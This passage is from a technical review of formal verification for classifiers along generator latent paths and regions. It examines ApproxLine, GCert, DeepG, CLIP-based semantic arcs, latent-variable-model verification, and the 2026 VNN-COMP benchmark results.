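| Detector | 23,820 | 4,804 |

The appendix is more likely to be right, because its numbers equal the sums of the hidden layers it lists, while the main text repeats the size of the face generator. If so, the composed digit network is about a fifth of the size of the one for faces, which helps explain why exact analysis no longer ran out of memory. On the main text's numbers, exact analysis would have succeeded on a network almost as large as the face network on which it ran out of memory.

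The appendix also seems to give the wrong size for the face generator's second layer. It lists 2,048 neurons, but the total of 74,128 requires 8,192. Anyone who rebuilds the network from the list would get a smaller generator than the one in the experiments.

The zonotope results are consistent with the double-exposure argument, but losses at unstable ReLUs could also have prevented the proofs. Mirman and colleagues did not report any test in which they divided the path into pieces before analysing it. In the time that ApproxLine needed for one pair of digits, DeepZono could have analysed about eight pieces of the path. On faces, the hybrid zonotope could have analysed well over a thousand. The experiments therefore show that these convex methods fail on whole paths, but not how they would perform on short pieces.

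### Turning a head

For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues used one photograph and its mirror image. They trained all four autoencoders for 20 epochs and ran the same detector on the resulting paths. Using the deterministic version of ApproxLine, they report that "in the worst case, 32 out of 40 attributes are entirely robust to flipping". This probably means at least 32 attributes stayed correct with every autoencoder, although "worst case" could refer to the worst image on a path.

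They add that every attribute without a proof failed somewhere on the path, so the relaxation left no true property unproved in these tests.

The probabilistic version gave these average lower bounds over the 40 attributes:

| Autoencoder | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| VAE32 | 0.82 |
| VAE64 | 0.83 |
| CycleAE32 | 0.85 |
| CycleAE64 | 0.90 |

The upper bounds were at most 0.000003 higher than the lower bounds. Differences this small approach the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. If the software used 32-bit arithmetic, the last digits of the bounds are less certain than the method implies, but the ranking of the autoencoders does not depend on them.

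The bounds are extremely precise for this one face, but the ranking depends on the choice of photograph, and another face could easily reverse the order of VAE32 and VAE64. The averages also don't show how the errors are distributed. An average of 0.90 could mean that four attributes are wrong on the whole path, or that eight are wrong on half of it. The first would suggest that the errors were already present at the start, and the second that the turn itself causes errors.

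Mirman and colleagues also describe the averages in two ways. Their formula measures attribute consistency, but their text refers to the correct attribute. The two measures differ whenever the detector is wrong at the start of the path.

CycleAE64 had the best score and was the fastest, at 30 seconds, though all four took less than 50. This is slightly surprising, because Mirman and colleagues expect better generators to produce more path pieces, which should take longer to analyse. One photograph is too little evidence to test that expectation, and a high score need not mean a better generator. A generator that barely turned the head could also score well, because the detector's answers would be unlikely to change.

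Because the detector was the same each time, any difference in score must come from the autoencoder, but this comparison doesn't show which network caused a particular error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* suggests looking at the counterexample. If the image shows a convincing face with glasses and the detector finds none, the detector is at fault. If the glasses are smeared, the generator probably needs more training data for that part of the latent space. ApproxLine can supply counterexamples from its exact segments, but Mirman and colleagues do not report examining any.

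### Adding a moustache

The moustache experiment has no second photograph to supply the end of the path. Mirman and colleagues instead calculated an attribute vector, a direction in latent space that stands for "more moustache". They followed a method that Larsen and colleagues had published in 2015. The encoder maps the training photographs to latent vectors, and the attribute vector is the difference between two averages:

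m = (mean of z over faces with a moustache) − (mean of z over faces without one).

They used about 80,000 training images for this. For a photograph with the encoding z₀, the path is then

z(α) = z₀ + 2αm, with α from 0 to 1.

It passes z₀ + m at the halfway point and ends at twice the average difference between the two groups.

The test covered one photograph and every attribute except the moustache. ApproxLine proved that the detector stayed correct along the whole path for 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young". The detector's answers were judged against the photograph's labels, so an attribute also counts as a failure if the detector gets it wrong on the reconstruction at α = 0, before the moustache appears. The detector's answer therefore stayed the same for at least 30 attributes.

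The "NoBeard" share of about 83.5% depends on the length of the path. If the detector answers "no beard" at first and changes its answer only once, at α ≈ 0.835, the change comes after the latent vector has moved by about 1.67m. With the same generator and detector, the share would then have been 100% on a path ending at z₀ + m, adding "NoBeard" to the proved attributes, and about 56% on a path continuing to z₀ + 3m with no further change of answer. Percentages from different paths are therefore comparable only if the paths represent similar amounts of change.

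It is also unclear whether "no beard" is still correct at the end of the path. The attribute vector contains every average difference between the two groups of faces, and men with moustaches are more likely than other people to have beards. For example, suppose a latent space has one number for the moustache and one for the beard. If the averages are (1, 0.6) for faces with a moustache and (0, 0.1) for the others, then m = (1, 0.5), and the path adds a beard at half the rate of the moustache. If the real attribute vector mixes the two in a similar way, the generator may have drawn a real beard on the last sixth of the path, and the detector's changed answer would be correct.

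## How can a path be made to follow one intended change?

A certificate for a latent path covers every image that the generator produces along it, including images with unintended changes, such as a beard that appears when only a moustache was meant to be added. Yuan and colleagues raise three objections to paths that join two given images. First, the end image may not exist. Making a dog that is lying down stand up, for example, would require a picture of the same dog standing. Second, other attributes may change along the path, so that turning a person's head also changes their gender. Third, the path may leave the intended range. Between a picture and a copy rotated by 30°, the generator may produce one rotated by 90°.

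These objections apply only partly to Mirman and colleagues' experiments. A mirror image is always available, and their moustache path used an attribute vector instead of a second photograph. But neither technique prevents unrelated changes, and an attribute vector requires labelled images.

The system that Yuan and colleagues propose, GCert, replaces the second image with a direction. For a unit vector v in latent space and a maximum extent δ, the path is

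z(α) = z₀ + αδv, with α from 0 to 1.

The direction v must meet two requirements, independence and continuity. Independence means moving along v changes one property of the image and leaves the others alone. Continuity means the property changes gradually, so the segment contains all the intermediate images and no others. GCert then passes the segment to an existing verifier, such as ExactLine for complete certification or GenProve for bounds on the share of the segment that satisfies the property being checked.

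### Directions from the generator's Jacobian

The Jacobian J of the generator at z₀ lists how fast each pixel value changes with each latent number. A small step Δz changes the image by about JΔz, and the squared size of this change is

‖JΔz‖² = Δzᵀ(JᵀJ)Δz.

The matrix JᵀJ has only as many rows and columns as there are latent dimensions. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions that change the image most, and its last eigenvectors hardly change it. GCert splits JᵀJ into a low-rank matrix R and a remainder E, which it treats as noise. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of R gives a set of orthogonal directions. If R has rank r, the first r directions change the image and the rest do not.

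This procedure needs no labels, but right angles do not guarantee that each direction has a single meaning. Suppose a generator has one latent number for smiling and one for age. Smiling changes the mouth by 1 and, because it creases the skin, the area around the eyes by 1. Ageing changes only the area around the eyes, also by 1. Then

J = [1 0; 1 1] and JᵀJ = [2 1; 1 1],

where semicolons separate the rows. The leading eigenvector is about (0.85, 0.53), so the strongest direction makes the face smile and age together. An SVD finds large changes in pixels, and a person still has to look at the images and decide what each direction means. In GCert's face experiments, a single category covers opening the eyes, closing them and adding glasses.

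The number of directions is also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues found about 35 for 256-by-256-pixel images of faces, but only two to four for the 32-by-32 photographs of CIFAR-10. GCert takes its factorisation from an earlier method, LowRankGAN, in which a setting controls how much of JᵀJ counts as noise. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) varied this setting and found that the estimated rank kept falling, levelling off only when the removed part was more than half the size of the original matrix. The leading directions may still be useful, but a count of 35 depends on the setting as well as on the generator.

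A direction that opens the eyes at one latent vector, z₀, could start to change the hair further along the path. In the published code, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, GCert computes the Jacobian J only at z₀ and then follows the resulting direction in a straight line. However, the Jacobian of a piecewise-linear generator is constant only within each linear region, and a path may cross thousands of regions. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) recomputes the local directions at each step, which produces a bent path. GCert does not do this, although it would be compatible with exact certification because ExactLine can process each straight step separately.

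### Changing only the eyes

For local edits, GCert divides the pixels into a foreground, such as the eyes, and a background. It computes a separate Jacobian for each and looks for directions that change the first but not the second. Let v be a direction that changes the foreground, and let the columns of B be the directions that leave the background unchanged. The edit then follows

s = BBᵀv,

which is the part of v that lies within the span of those columns.

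For example, suppose that raising either of two latent numbers opens the eyes, but raising the first also changes the hair. The direction with the greatest effect on the eyes raises both equally, (0.71, 0.71). Changing only the second number doesn't affect the hair, so B has the single column (0, 1) and the projection gives s = (0, 0.71). The eyes still open, but half as far per unit of α as without the projection. If every direction that opened the eyes also changed the hair, s would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

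The user has to mark the foreground by hand. In the code's example for 256-by-256 faces, the eye region is a rectangle 20 pixels high and 115 wide, which includes the skin between the eyes. The projection protects the background only near z₀, because it too relies on a Jacobian computed at z₀.

*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) applies the same kind of projection to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. It uses the Jacobian of the model's prediction of the finished image. This Jacobian has its lowest rank at intermediate noise levels. The method is for editing and provides no certificates.

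Rotation, weather and artistic styles require extra training. To get a rotation direction, Yuan and colleagues train the generator on randomly rotated copies of the images. For weather and artistic styles, they train a separate CycleGAN for each style, with an additional input that controls the strength of the effect. They then certify the path created by varying this input, instead of a path through a latent space.

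### The sign in the continuity penalty

Yuan and colleagues define continuity by a two-sided Lipschitz condition. For some constant C and all latent vectors z and z′,

(1/C)‖z − z′‖ ≤ d(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C‖z − z′‖,

where d measures how much two images differ in meaning. The upper bound prevents sudden jumps, and the lower bound ensures that different latent vectors give different images. To achieve this, GCert adds a penalty to the generator's training loss. Each training step draws two random latent vectors z₀ and z₁ and a random λ between 0 and 1. With zλ = z₀ + λ(z₁ − z₀), the printed penalty is

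‖λG(z₁) − G(zλ) − (1 − λ)G(z₀)‖.

The last minus sign appears to be a mistake. At λ = 0, zλ equals z₀ and the expression becomes 2‖G(z₀)‖, which is zero only if every pixel value of G(z₀) is zero. Consider a pixel that has the same value p in every image, which is as continuous as a pixel can be. Its contribution inside the norm is

λp − p − (1 − λ)p = −2(1 − λ)p,

and the average of its square over λ is 4p²/3. The penalty therefore pulls pixels towards zero, which means black on a scale from 0 to 1 and medium grey on a scale from −1 to 1. The only generator that avoids it completely draws the same blank image for every latent vector.

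The published code has the same sign error as the printed formula. The error may come from *Rethinking conditional GAN training* (Ramasinghe, Farazi and colleagues, 2020), which prints a penalty with the same minus sign but with a real target image in place of G(z₁). Ramasinghe and colleagues say their training "encourages" a two-sided Lipschitz condition, whereas Yuan and colleagues say theirs guarantees it.

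With the sign corrected, the penalty is

‖λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(zλ)‖.

The penalty is now zero for a constant pixel, but it pulls every intermediate image towards the pixel-wise average of the two end images, which is the double exposure that a good generator avoids. In the moving-dot example, the correct middle image is (0, 0) and the average is (0.5, 0.5), so the correct generator receives a penalty of 0.71, while one that cross-fades receives none. Cross-fades would make certification much easier because the image path would be straight, but they can be produced without a generator by blending the two end images directly.

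The rest of the training loss discourages both effects, since a discriminator can learn to recognise blank images and double exposures. Yuan and colleagues argue that the penalty should do no harm because they keep the original loss, but training on the sum of two losses can improve one at the expense of the other. Their printed examples show digits that turn gradually, so the penalty evidently did not dominate. Sampling z₀ and z₁ close together would be safer, because averaging two nearly identical images produces little visible doubling.

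### Does continuity put the right images on the path?

Even a corrected penalty of zero would not prove the Lipschitz condition. A generator that outputs the same face for every latent vector has zero penalty but violates the lower bound everywhere. The proof in the extended version of the paper assumes that the Jacobian's norm has a maximum A and a minimum 1/B, then sets C to the larger of A and B, so it assumes much of what it should prove. The usual matrix norm also measures change in the direction in which the image changes most, while the lower bound concerns the direction in which it changes least.

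A piecewise-linear generator always has some upper bound because it has finitely many affine pieces, so what matters is the size of C. The lower bound conflicts with GCert's method for independence, which relies on latent directions that leave the image or its background unchanged. Moving along a direction that leaves the whole image unchanged gives d = 0, which violates the lower bound. The two are compatible only if the lower bound applies to the chosen direction alone. Yuan and colleagues estimated C from 10,000 inputs per generator, but other inputs could require a larger value.

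Even if the condition holds with a small C, the segment may still miss intended images or contain unintended ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that it misses none, because a missing image would imply two latent vectors with the same output. But the missing image might come from a latent vector that is not on the segment, or from none at all. They also argue that the segment contains no unintended image, because one could appear only through a sudden jump, but unwanted changes can also be gradual.

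A path that rotates a digit from 0° to 30° while moving it slightly to the right and back has both errors. It omits the digit rotated by 15° in its original position and includes shifted digits that are not part of the intended change. The path can still satisfy the continuity condition because the image changes smoothly and never repeats. A path that rotates the digit to 90° and then back to 30° can also satisfy the condition if, for example, the strokes gradually thicken so that no image occurs twice.

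A sound verifier's proof about the generated images still holds. If ExactLine proves that the classifier outputs "3" on the whole segment, the proof covers every image that G generates from that segment. It does not prove that those images are "all rotations up to 30°".

Yuan and colleagues tested the description by generating 100 random pairs of images for each of four geometric changes and checking 100 random points between each pair, which gave 10,000 checks per change. A check passed if the position, angle or size at that point differed from that of an end image by no more than the end images differed from each other. All the checks passed, including those for rotations of up to 30° and translations of up to 10 pixels. However, points on the same path are not independent evidence. With no failures in 100 pairs, the 95% upper limit on the proportion of bad paths is about 3% for each change.

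The checks measured the smallest rectangle around each digit, which would not reveal a change in the digit's shape inside it. Shearing changes the rectangle's size and angle, so this method could not test whether shearing was independent of scaling and rotation. Changes such as opening the eyes had no comparable measurement, and the evidence for them consists of example images.

### A comparison with exact rotations

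For rotations and translations, a verifier can work from the formula instead of learning from examples. DeepG, presented by Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, encloses each pixel of the transformed image between two linear functions of the transformation's parameters. It finds each function in three steps:

1. It samples some parameter values and finds the best linear bound for those samples.
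2. It calculates a guaranteed limit on how far the bound can be violated between the samples.
3. It shifts the bound by that amount.

In their example, one pixel of a digit darkens as the digit turns by an angle φ between 0 and π/4. Five samples give a candidate lower bound of 1.07 − 0.90φ. The second step finds that the pixel falls below this line by 0.08 at most, with an error of up to 0.02. Subtracting both numbers from the line gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, a valid lower bound for every angle in the range.

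DeepG passes these bounds to the convex verifier DeepPoly. For rotations of up to ±30°, it certified 87.8% of correctly classified digits, compared with 7.1% when the pixel bounds came from interval arithmetic. DeepG can also combine changes, whereas a single latent direction covers only one. For simultaneous scaling, rotation and changes of brightness and contrast, it certified 34% of the digits, while interval arithmetic certified none.

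Yuan and colleagues compared the width of the pixel bounds on 100 digits:

| Change | DeepG, average width | GCert, average width | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 30° | 0.120 | 0.075 | 37.5% |
| Translation by up to 4 pixels | 0.144 | 0.087 | 39.6% |

The reduction is about 40% according to the results section, but GCert's input set is about 60% tighter according to the introduction. The larger figure may come from dividing the difference by GCert's width instead of DeepG's, since DeepG's bounds are 60% wider than GCert's for rotation and 66% wider for translation.

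Narrower bounds are an advantage only if both methods enclose the same images. DeepG's bounds provably contain every image that the rotation formula produces, while GCert's contain the images its generator produces. GCert's bounds would also be narrower if the generator turned the digit too little or blurred its edges. Rotating the digits by formula and counting the pixel values that fall outside GCert's bounds would test this directly, but Yuan and colleagues report only the widths. They point out that the width understates GCert's precision, because its actual output is a chain of segments, which also records which pixel values occur together.

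GCert took about 0.2 seconds per digit and DeepG took more than 2, but GCert ran on a graphics card and DeepG on ordinary processors. Yuan and colleagues do not attribute the difference in speed to their method. GCert also needed 150 seconds to train the generator, which was done once for all the digits.

### Digits, faces and bad weather

With ExactLine as the verifier, GCert measured how far each of 100 digits could change before a classifier's answer did. The averages were:

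| Classifier | Rotation | Translation | Scaling | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 pixels | 32% | 0.98 s |
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 52.9° | 7.6 pixels | 39% | 1.76 s |
| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 72.3° | 9.1 pixels | 44% | 3.86 s |
| The same, trained on transformed digits | 90.0° | 9.3 pixels | 51% | 3.85 s |

Convolutional layers, greater depth and training on transformed digits were all associated with higher tolerance to rotation. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on one network of each kind. The angles also depend on the generator, because a latent path has no inherent scale in degrees. An average of exactly 90.0° suggests that the search stopped at that angle. A 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, so this much tolerance may not be desirable.

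In the face-recognition test described earlier, changing the eyes had by far the largest effect, with bounds of 60.3% and 69.7%. The bounds were 97.6% and 100% for turning the head, 95.0% and 98.1% for hair colour, and 90.3% and 95.2% for nose size. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on the eyes. The bounds are consistent with this, but the comparison is fair only if the changes are equally strong.

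A second face experiment used a larger network, a ResNet, and tried to make the changes comparable by measuring the average difference over the pixels that changed. Even large geometric changes rarely altered the classification, while style changes often did. Local changes had more effect than global ones. Because the measure ignores unchanged pixels, closing the eyes can score as high as changing the whole picture.

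The driving experiment asked whether a network kept its steering decision as rain or fog was added to 500 road scenes of 256 by 128 pixels. The verifier was AI², an incomplete method that can handle images of this size. It certified the following shares:

| Weather | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

The steering network really fails in some of the remaining scenes, and in others the proof was too imprecise to succeed, but the proportions are unknown. Fog may therefore be harder for the network or just harder for the verifier.

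These success rates are surprisingly high for a verifier that uses convex sets, given that verification with zonotopes proved nothing on whole paths between faces or digits. The rates are probably high because fog and rain don't move the road. The average of a clear scene and a foggy one looks like the same scene in light fog, so the convex hull of the path contains few images unlike those the network was trained on. GCert's code produces the weather with image-processing filters, and the generator learns to imitate them, so the certificates apply to imitations of a software filter, not to photographs of real fog.

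### Defining the change in words

GCert needs a generator whose training data contain the intended change. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues published a method that needs only two short texts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a triangular gyoza". It works with vision-language models such as CLIP, which map images and texts to vectors of length 1 in a shared embedding space. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class c whose text vector u_c has the largest inner product ⟨z, u_c⟩ with the image's vector z.

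Let u and u′ be the vectors of the two texts. They span a plane, which Yang and colleagues call the semantic plane. One axis of the plane, e₁, is u itself, and the other, e₂, is the part of u′ at right angles to u, scaled to length 1. The image vector splits into a part inside the plane, of length r, and a part z⊥ at right angles to it. The method turns the first part and leaves the second alone:

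γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.

The starting angle is the image's own, so the path begins exactly at z. The path ends at the angle of the target text or, if one is available, of a picture with the desired property. The path is an arc, and all its points have length 1.

The margin between classes c and c′ is the inner product of γ(φ) with u_c − u_c′, which has the form

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C.

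The margin between classes c and c′ at angle φ is A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where A = r⟨e₁, u_c − u_c′⟩, B = r⟨e₂, u_c − u_c′⟩ and C = ⟨z⊥, u_c − u_c′⟩. This equals R cos(φ − ψ) + C, where R = √(A² + B²) and ψ is the angle of the point (A, B). Unless R is zero, the margin is zero at no more than two angles in a full turn. The method calculates these angles for every pair of classes and sorts them. The predicted class cannot change between neighbouring angles, so one evaluation per interval is enough to label the whole arc.

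For example, let A = 0.3, B = −0.4 and C = 0.1, and let φ run from 0° to 60°. Then R is 0.5, ψ is −53.1°, and the margin is zero where cos(φ + 53.1°) = −0.2, which gives φ = 48.4°. With only these two classes, the predicted class stays the same on the first 81% of the arc.

This calculation is exact for the arc, but the arc may not match how real images change. Yang and colleagues therefore allow the true vector to lie up to a distance δ from γ(φ). This changes the margin by at most δ‖u_c − u_c′‖, so the answer is certain wherever the margin exceeds this bound. If the bound is 0.1 in the example, the certified part of the arc ends at 36.9° instead of 48.4°, and the rest is undecided.

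The allowance cannot be very large. Since γ(φ) has length 1, the margin never exceeds ‖u_c − u_c′‖, so nothing can be certified once δ reaches 1. Yang and colleagues define δ as a limit on the distance between the vectors of a matching image and text, so δ must be at least 1 if any such pair has an inner product of 0.5 or less. CLIP's image and text vectors are known to lie some distance apart, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap makes the bound conservative. In their experiments they chose values of δ rather than estimating the actual value.

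### Comparing the arc with sequences of pictures

To test whether the arcs follow the intended changes, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of pictures in which one property changes gradually. They generated some with multimodal language models and assembled the others from eight collections of real images, ranking candidates with CLIP and then selecting pictures by hand. They fitted a reference arc to the vectors of each sequence and calculated the share of the arc on which CLIP's prediction stayed the same. Their error measure is the average difference between this share and the corresponding share of the certified path.

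The baseline was ExactLine on a straight line between the first and last pictures, which is a cross-fade. The CLIP model in these experiments is a transformer and not piecewise-linear, so ExactLine's guarantee of exactness does not carry over to a path that starts in pixel space. Some of the errors, in percentage points, were:

| Pictures and change | Cross-fade | Arc to target text | Arc to target picture |
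|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pets, texture | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Generated flowers, shape | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Generated food, colour | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Real cars, colour | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Real video frames, viewpoint | 30.1 | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| Real aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Real aircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |

The arcs were usually closer to the reference than the cross-fades were, often by a wide margin. Text alone did slightly worse than a cross-fade in three cases, two of which are in the table. All three methods failed on changes in the viewpoint of aircraft. Some other comparisons gave an error of exactly zero. Yang and colleagues treat this as weak evidence because it can mean that the answer never changed on the reference arc.

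The test also favours the arcs in two ways. First, the arc to a target picture uses the last picture of the sequence, which also helps determine the reference. Second, CLIP supplies the path under test, the reference and the ranking of the real pictures. If CLIP represents "triangular" wrongly, the same mistake can affect all three and leave the error small.

### What is lost without an image

With a generator, anyone can look at the picture where the classifier's answer changes. In the earlier example, CLIP's answer changes from "gyoza" to "samosa" at 0.77 of the way to "triangular". A picture of that point could show an obvious gyoza, making the new answer an error, or something most people would call a samosa. However, the method produces only a vector there, and CLIP may not map any image to it. Yang and colleagues retrieve the most similar pictures from a collection as a visual reference,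 but these show other dishes, not the original gyoza after the change.

The text-based certificate also covers less of the classifier. A proof about f∘G covers every layer between the image's pixels and the scores, including any that might process an unusual picture incorrectly. The text-based method starts after the image encoder and covers only the comparison with the text vectors. The result therefore has a simple formula, but the certificate cannot detect encoder errors, such as a wrong embedding for a triangular gyoza.

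A poor choice of words can produce a long certified interval. The margin changes along the arc only through the terms with A and B, which are proportional to r. If the image vector has almost no component in the semantic plane, r is close to zero and the margin hardly changes at any angle. The method then certifies the whole arc because the image vector barely moves, whether or not the classifier can handle the change the words describe.

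## Can certification cover a region of latent space instead of a line?

The certificates discussed so far cover one change at a time, such as a turning head or thickening fog. Outside a test, changes often happen together, as when a person turns their head and begins to smile while the light fades. If each change has its own latent direction, the combinations form a region with one dimension per change. A certificate is defined the same way for a region, but computing one can take vastly more work.

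### Points have an order and hyperplanes do not

A neuron in the first ReLU layer switches on or off where a weighted sum of the latent numbers crosses zero. On a latent path, this happens at one point at most. In a two-dimensional region it happens along a line, in a three-dimensional region on a plane, and in general on a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the region.

ExactLine can sort its cuts by α, but hyperplanes have no such order. They cross one another and divide the region into many-sided cells. With n neurons and d dimensions, the number of cells is at most

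C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For a single layer of 100 neurons, this gives:

| Dimensions | Largest possible number of cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 5 | 79,375,496 |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ |

Later layers can cut every cell again. A single cell is also harder to check than a segment, because checking the endpoints is no longer enough. A box has 32 corners in five dimensions and about 10¹⁹ in 64 dimensions. A linear program can find the lowest score in a cell without listing the corners, but the verifier has to solve one for each cell. SyReNN, the successor to ExactLine, extends the exact method to two-dimensional regions.

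Cutting the region into equal boxes leads to the same growth. With 100 parts per axis, a line needs 100 boxes and a five-dimensional region needs 10¹⁰. At one millisecond per box, the line takes 0.1 seconds and the region takes about 116 days.

### Leaving the generator out of the proof

One way to reduce the computation is to shorten the network. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023), Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid passing bounds through the generator. A latent-variable model (LVM) is a generative model, such as a VAE, that links images to latent vectors. Hanspal and Lomuscio build theirs on the classifier's internal features.

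The method divides the classifier into two parts. The early layers turn an image into a list of features, and the remaining layers, the task head, turn the features into an answer. A small extra network, the encoding head, maps the features to a latent vector of the same size. This map is invertible, so each latent vector corresponds to exactly one list of features. The verifier can therefore start with a set of latent vectors, carry bounds through the inverse of the encoding head to get a set of features, and then carry those through the task head. The decoder is used only to train the model and to turn latent counterexamples into pictures.

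The method accepts several kinds of latent set. A segment joins the encodings of two images. An axis set varies a latent number that training has tied to one attribute or pose angle. A region contains every latent vector z with

‖z − e(x)‖∞ < ε,

where e(x) is the encoding of the image x, so each latent number may change by up to ε independently of the others. The definition of a segment contains a slip. It gives α a separate value for each latent dimension, which would produce the whole box between the two encodings, although the text describes a path.

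For the main comparison, Hanspal and Lomuscio used 100 head-turning segments and a classifier that predicts gender from faces of 64 by 64 pixels. They compared their method with the usual composition of decoder and classifier, using the same underlying verifier:

| Verified network | Activations | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny decoder and classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
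| Deeper decoder and classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet18 decoder and classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Inverse head and task head, 32 latent numbers | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Inverse head and task head, 392 latent numbers | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The method is faster because the verifier has far fewer activations to process. It also proved 92 to 96 of 100 segments in under five seconds each for ResNet18 classifiers of faces, traffic signs and three-dimensional objects.

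The number of proofs rises from 61 to 99 because the new method certifies lists of features, whereas the usual composition certifies the images that the decoder generates. A better verifier could not have proved more with the tiny decoder, since the verifier had already settled every case and found 39 violations. If the classifier's early layers mapped a half-turned face to features outside the certified set, the new method's certificate would not reveal it.

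The two questions can have different answers. Only 34% of the latent counterexamples for faces, and 85% of those for traffic signs, still fooled the complete classifier after the decoder turned them into images. A short search near each false counterexample usually found a genuine one, which raised the proportions to 100% and 92%. The method is therefore good at finding faults, but its certificates still don't cover the early layers.

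Even with the shorter network, only very small regions could be certified. Along a single trained axis, many images kept their classification over almost the entire range. When all 32 latent numbers could vary, the largest ε with any proofs was 0.01, and fewer than 10% of attempts succeeded. Since the latent numbers roughly follow a standard normal distribution, a change of 0.01 is only about a hundredth of their standard deviation. Hanspal and Lomuscio do not say how many failures were real violations and how many came from loose bounds.

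### A car at a stated distance

The verification competition's benchmark that joins a GAN's generator to its discriminator has fewer latent dimensions and keeps the complete generator. Ladner and colleagues call it cGAN, after the conditional generative adversarial network, a GAN whose generator also receives a description of the image to generate. Here the generator receives the distance from a car to the vehicle ahead, along with four noise numbers that control the surroundings, and generates the view from the car. The discriminator returns a score for realism and an estimate of the distance.

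The joined network thus has five inputs. Each task limits the distance and the noise to small ranges and requires the estimated distance to stay within a slightly wider range around the same centre. A proof shows that the two networks agree throughout the region, but the vehicle in the image could still be at the wrong distance if the generator and the discriminator share an error.

There are 21 tasks for eight networks, which have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Some are convolutional and others contain a vision transformer, and the images measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The time limits add up to six hours, or about 17 minutes per task. The 2026 results were:

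| Tool | Reported as true | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each solved 20 of the 21 tasks. SobolBox reported more properties as true than any other tool, but it relies on samples and optimisation, so its reports are not proofs. Four tools found counterexamples but proved nothing, which is unsurprising because a counterexample needs only one point, while a proof has to cover the entire region.

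The tools took from about 3 seconds to almost 13 minutes when they reported a property as true, and from a fraction of a second to about a minute and a half when they found a counterexample.

The number of ranked tools grew from seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 in 2026. α,β-CROWN won the regular track in both years. CORA did not attempt the cGAN benchmark in 2025, and PyRAT moved from CPUs to a machine with a GPU in 2026. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and one of them, Stanley Bak, had also helped design the cGAN benchmark.

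The 2026 organisers also tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the specified range, but they must now lie exactly inside it. A difference in solved tasks between the two years would therefore reflect changes in rules and hardware as well as progress in the verifiers.

### How branch and bound makes the region manageable

The three most successful tools all use branch and bound. The verifier first computes convex bounds for the whole region. If these don't prove the property, it splits the problem in two and computes bounds for each part, repeating this until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. Each part has its own convex set, so the proof no longer has to cover blends of images from opposite ends of the region.

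The verifier usually divides the problem either by halving the range of an input, such as one of the noise numbers, or by splitting an unstable ReLU into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation is exact. α,β-CROWN adds the condition for each case to its linear bounds, which tightens them further, and computes the bounds on a GPU.

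SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, shows how much the division helps. It searches for counterexamples and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, but never divides the problem. On the benchmark that joins a generator of sheared digits to a digit classifier, it proved 53 of the 64 true properties, while six other tools proved all 64 and found all eight violations. Another benchmark, LinearizeNN, joins a cGAN to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two noise values. SuperSimple proved 14 of the 59 true properties on this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN, which uses the same library for its linear bounds, proved all 59.

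Branch and bound can also avoid dividing inputs that have little effect. Suppose the moving-dot generator had four noise inputs besides α, each of which could change both pixels by up to 0.01. Halving all five inputs would create 32 boxes. Halving only α creates two, and that is enough for the proof because the darker pixel never exceeds 0.04 in either box, far below the limit of 0.25. If a harder property required splitting α into 100 parts but left the other inputs whole, 100 boxes would suffice, instead of the 10¹⁰ needed to split all five inputs that finely.

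This saving depends on the network. If all five inputs interact strongly, the verifier may have to divide all of them, which brings back the exponential growth. The small input ranges in the cGAN benchmark also help, because fewer neurons can switch within a small region.

### Free noise in a control loop

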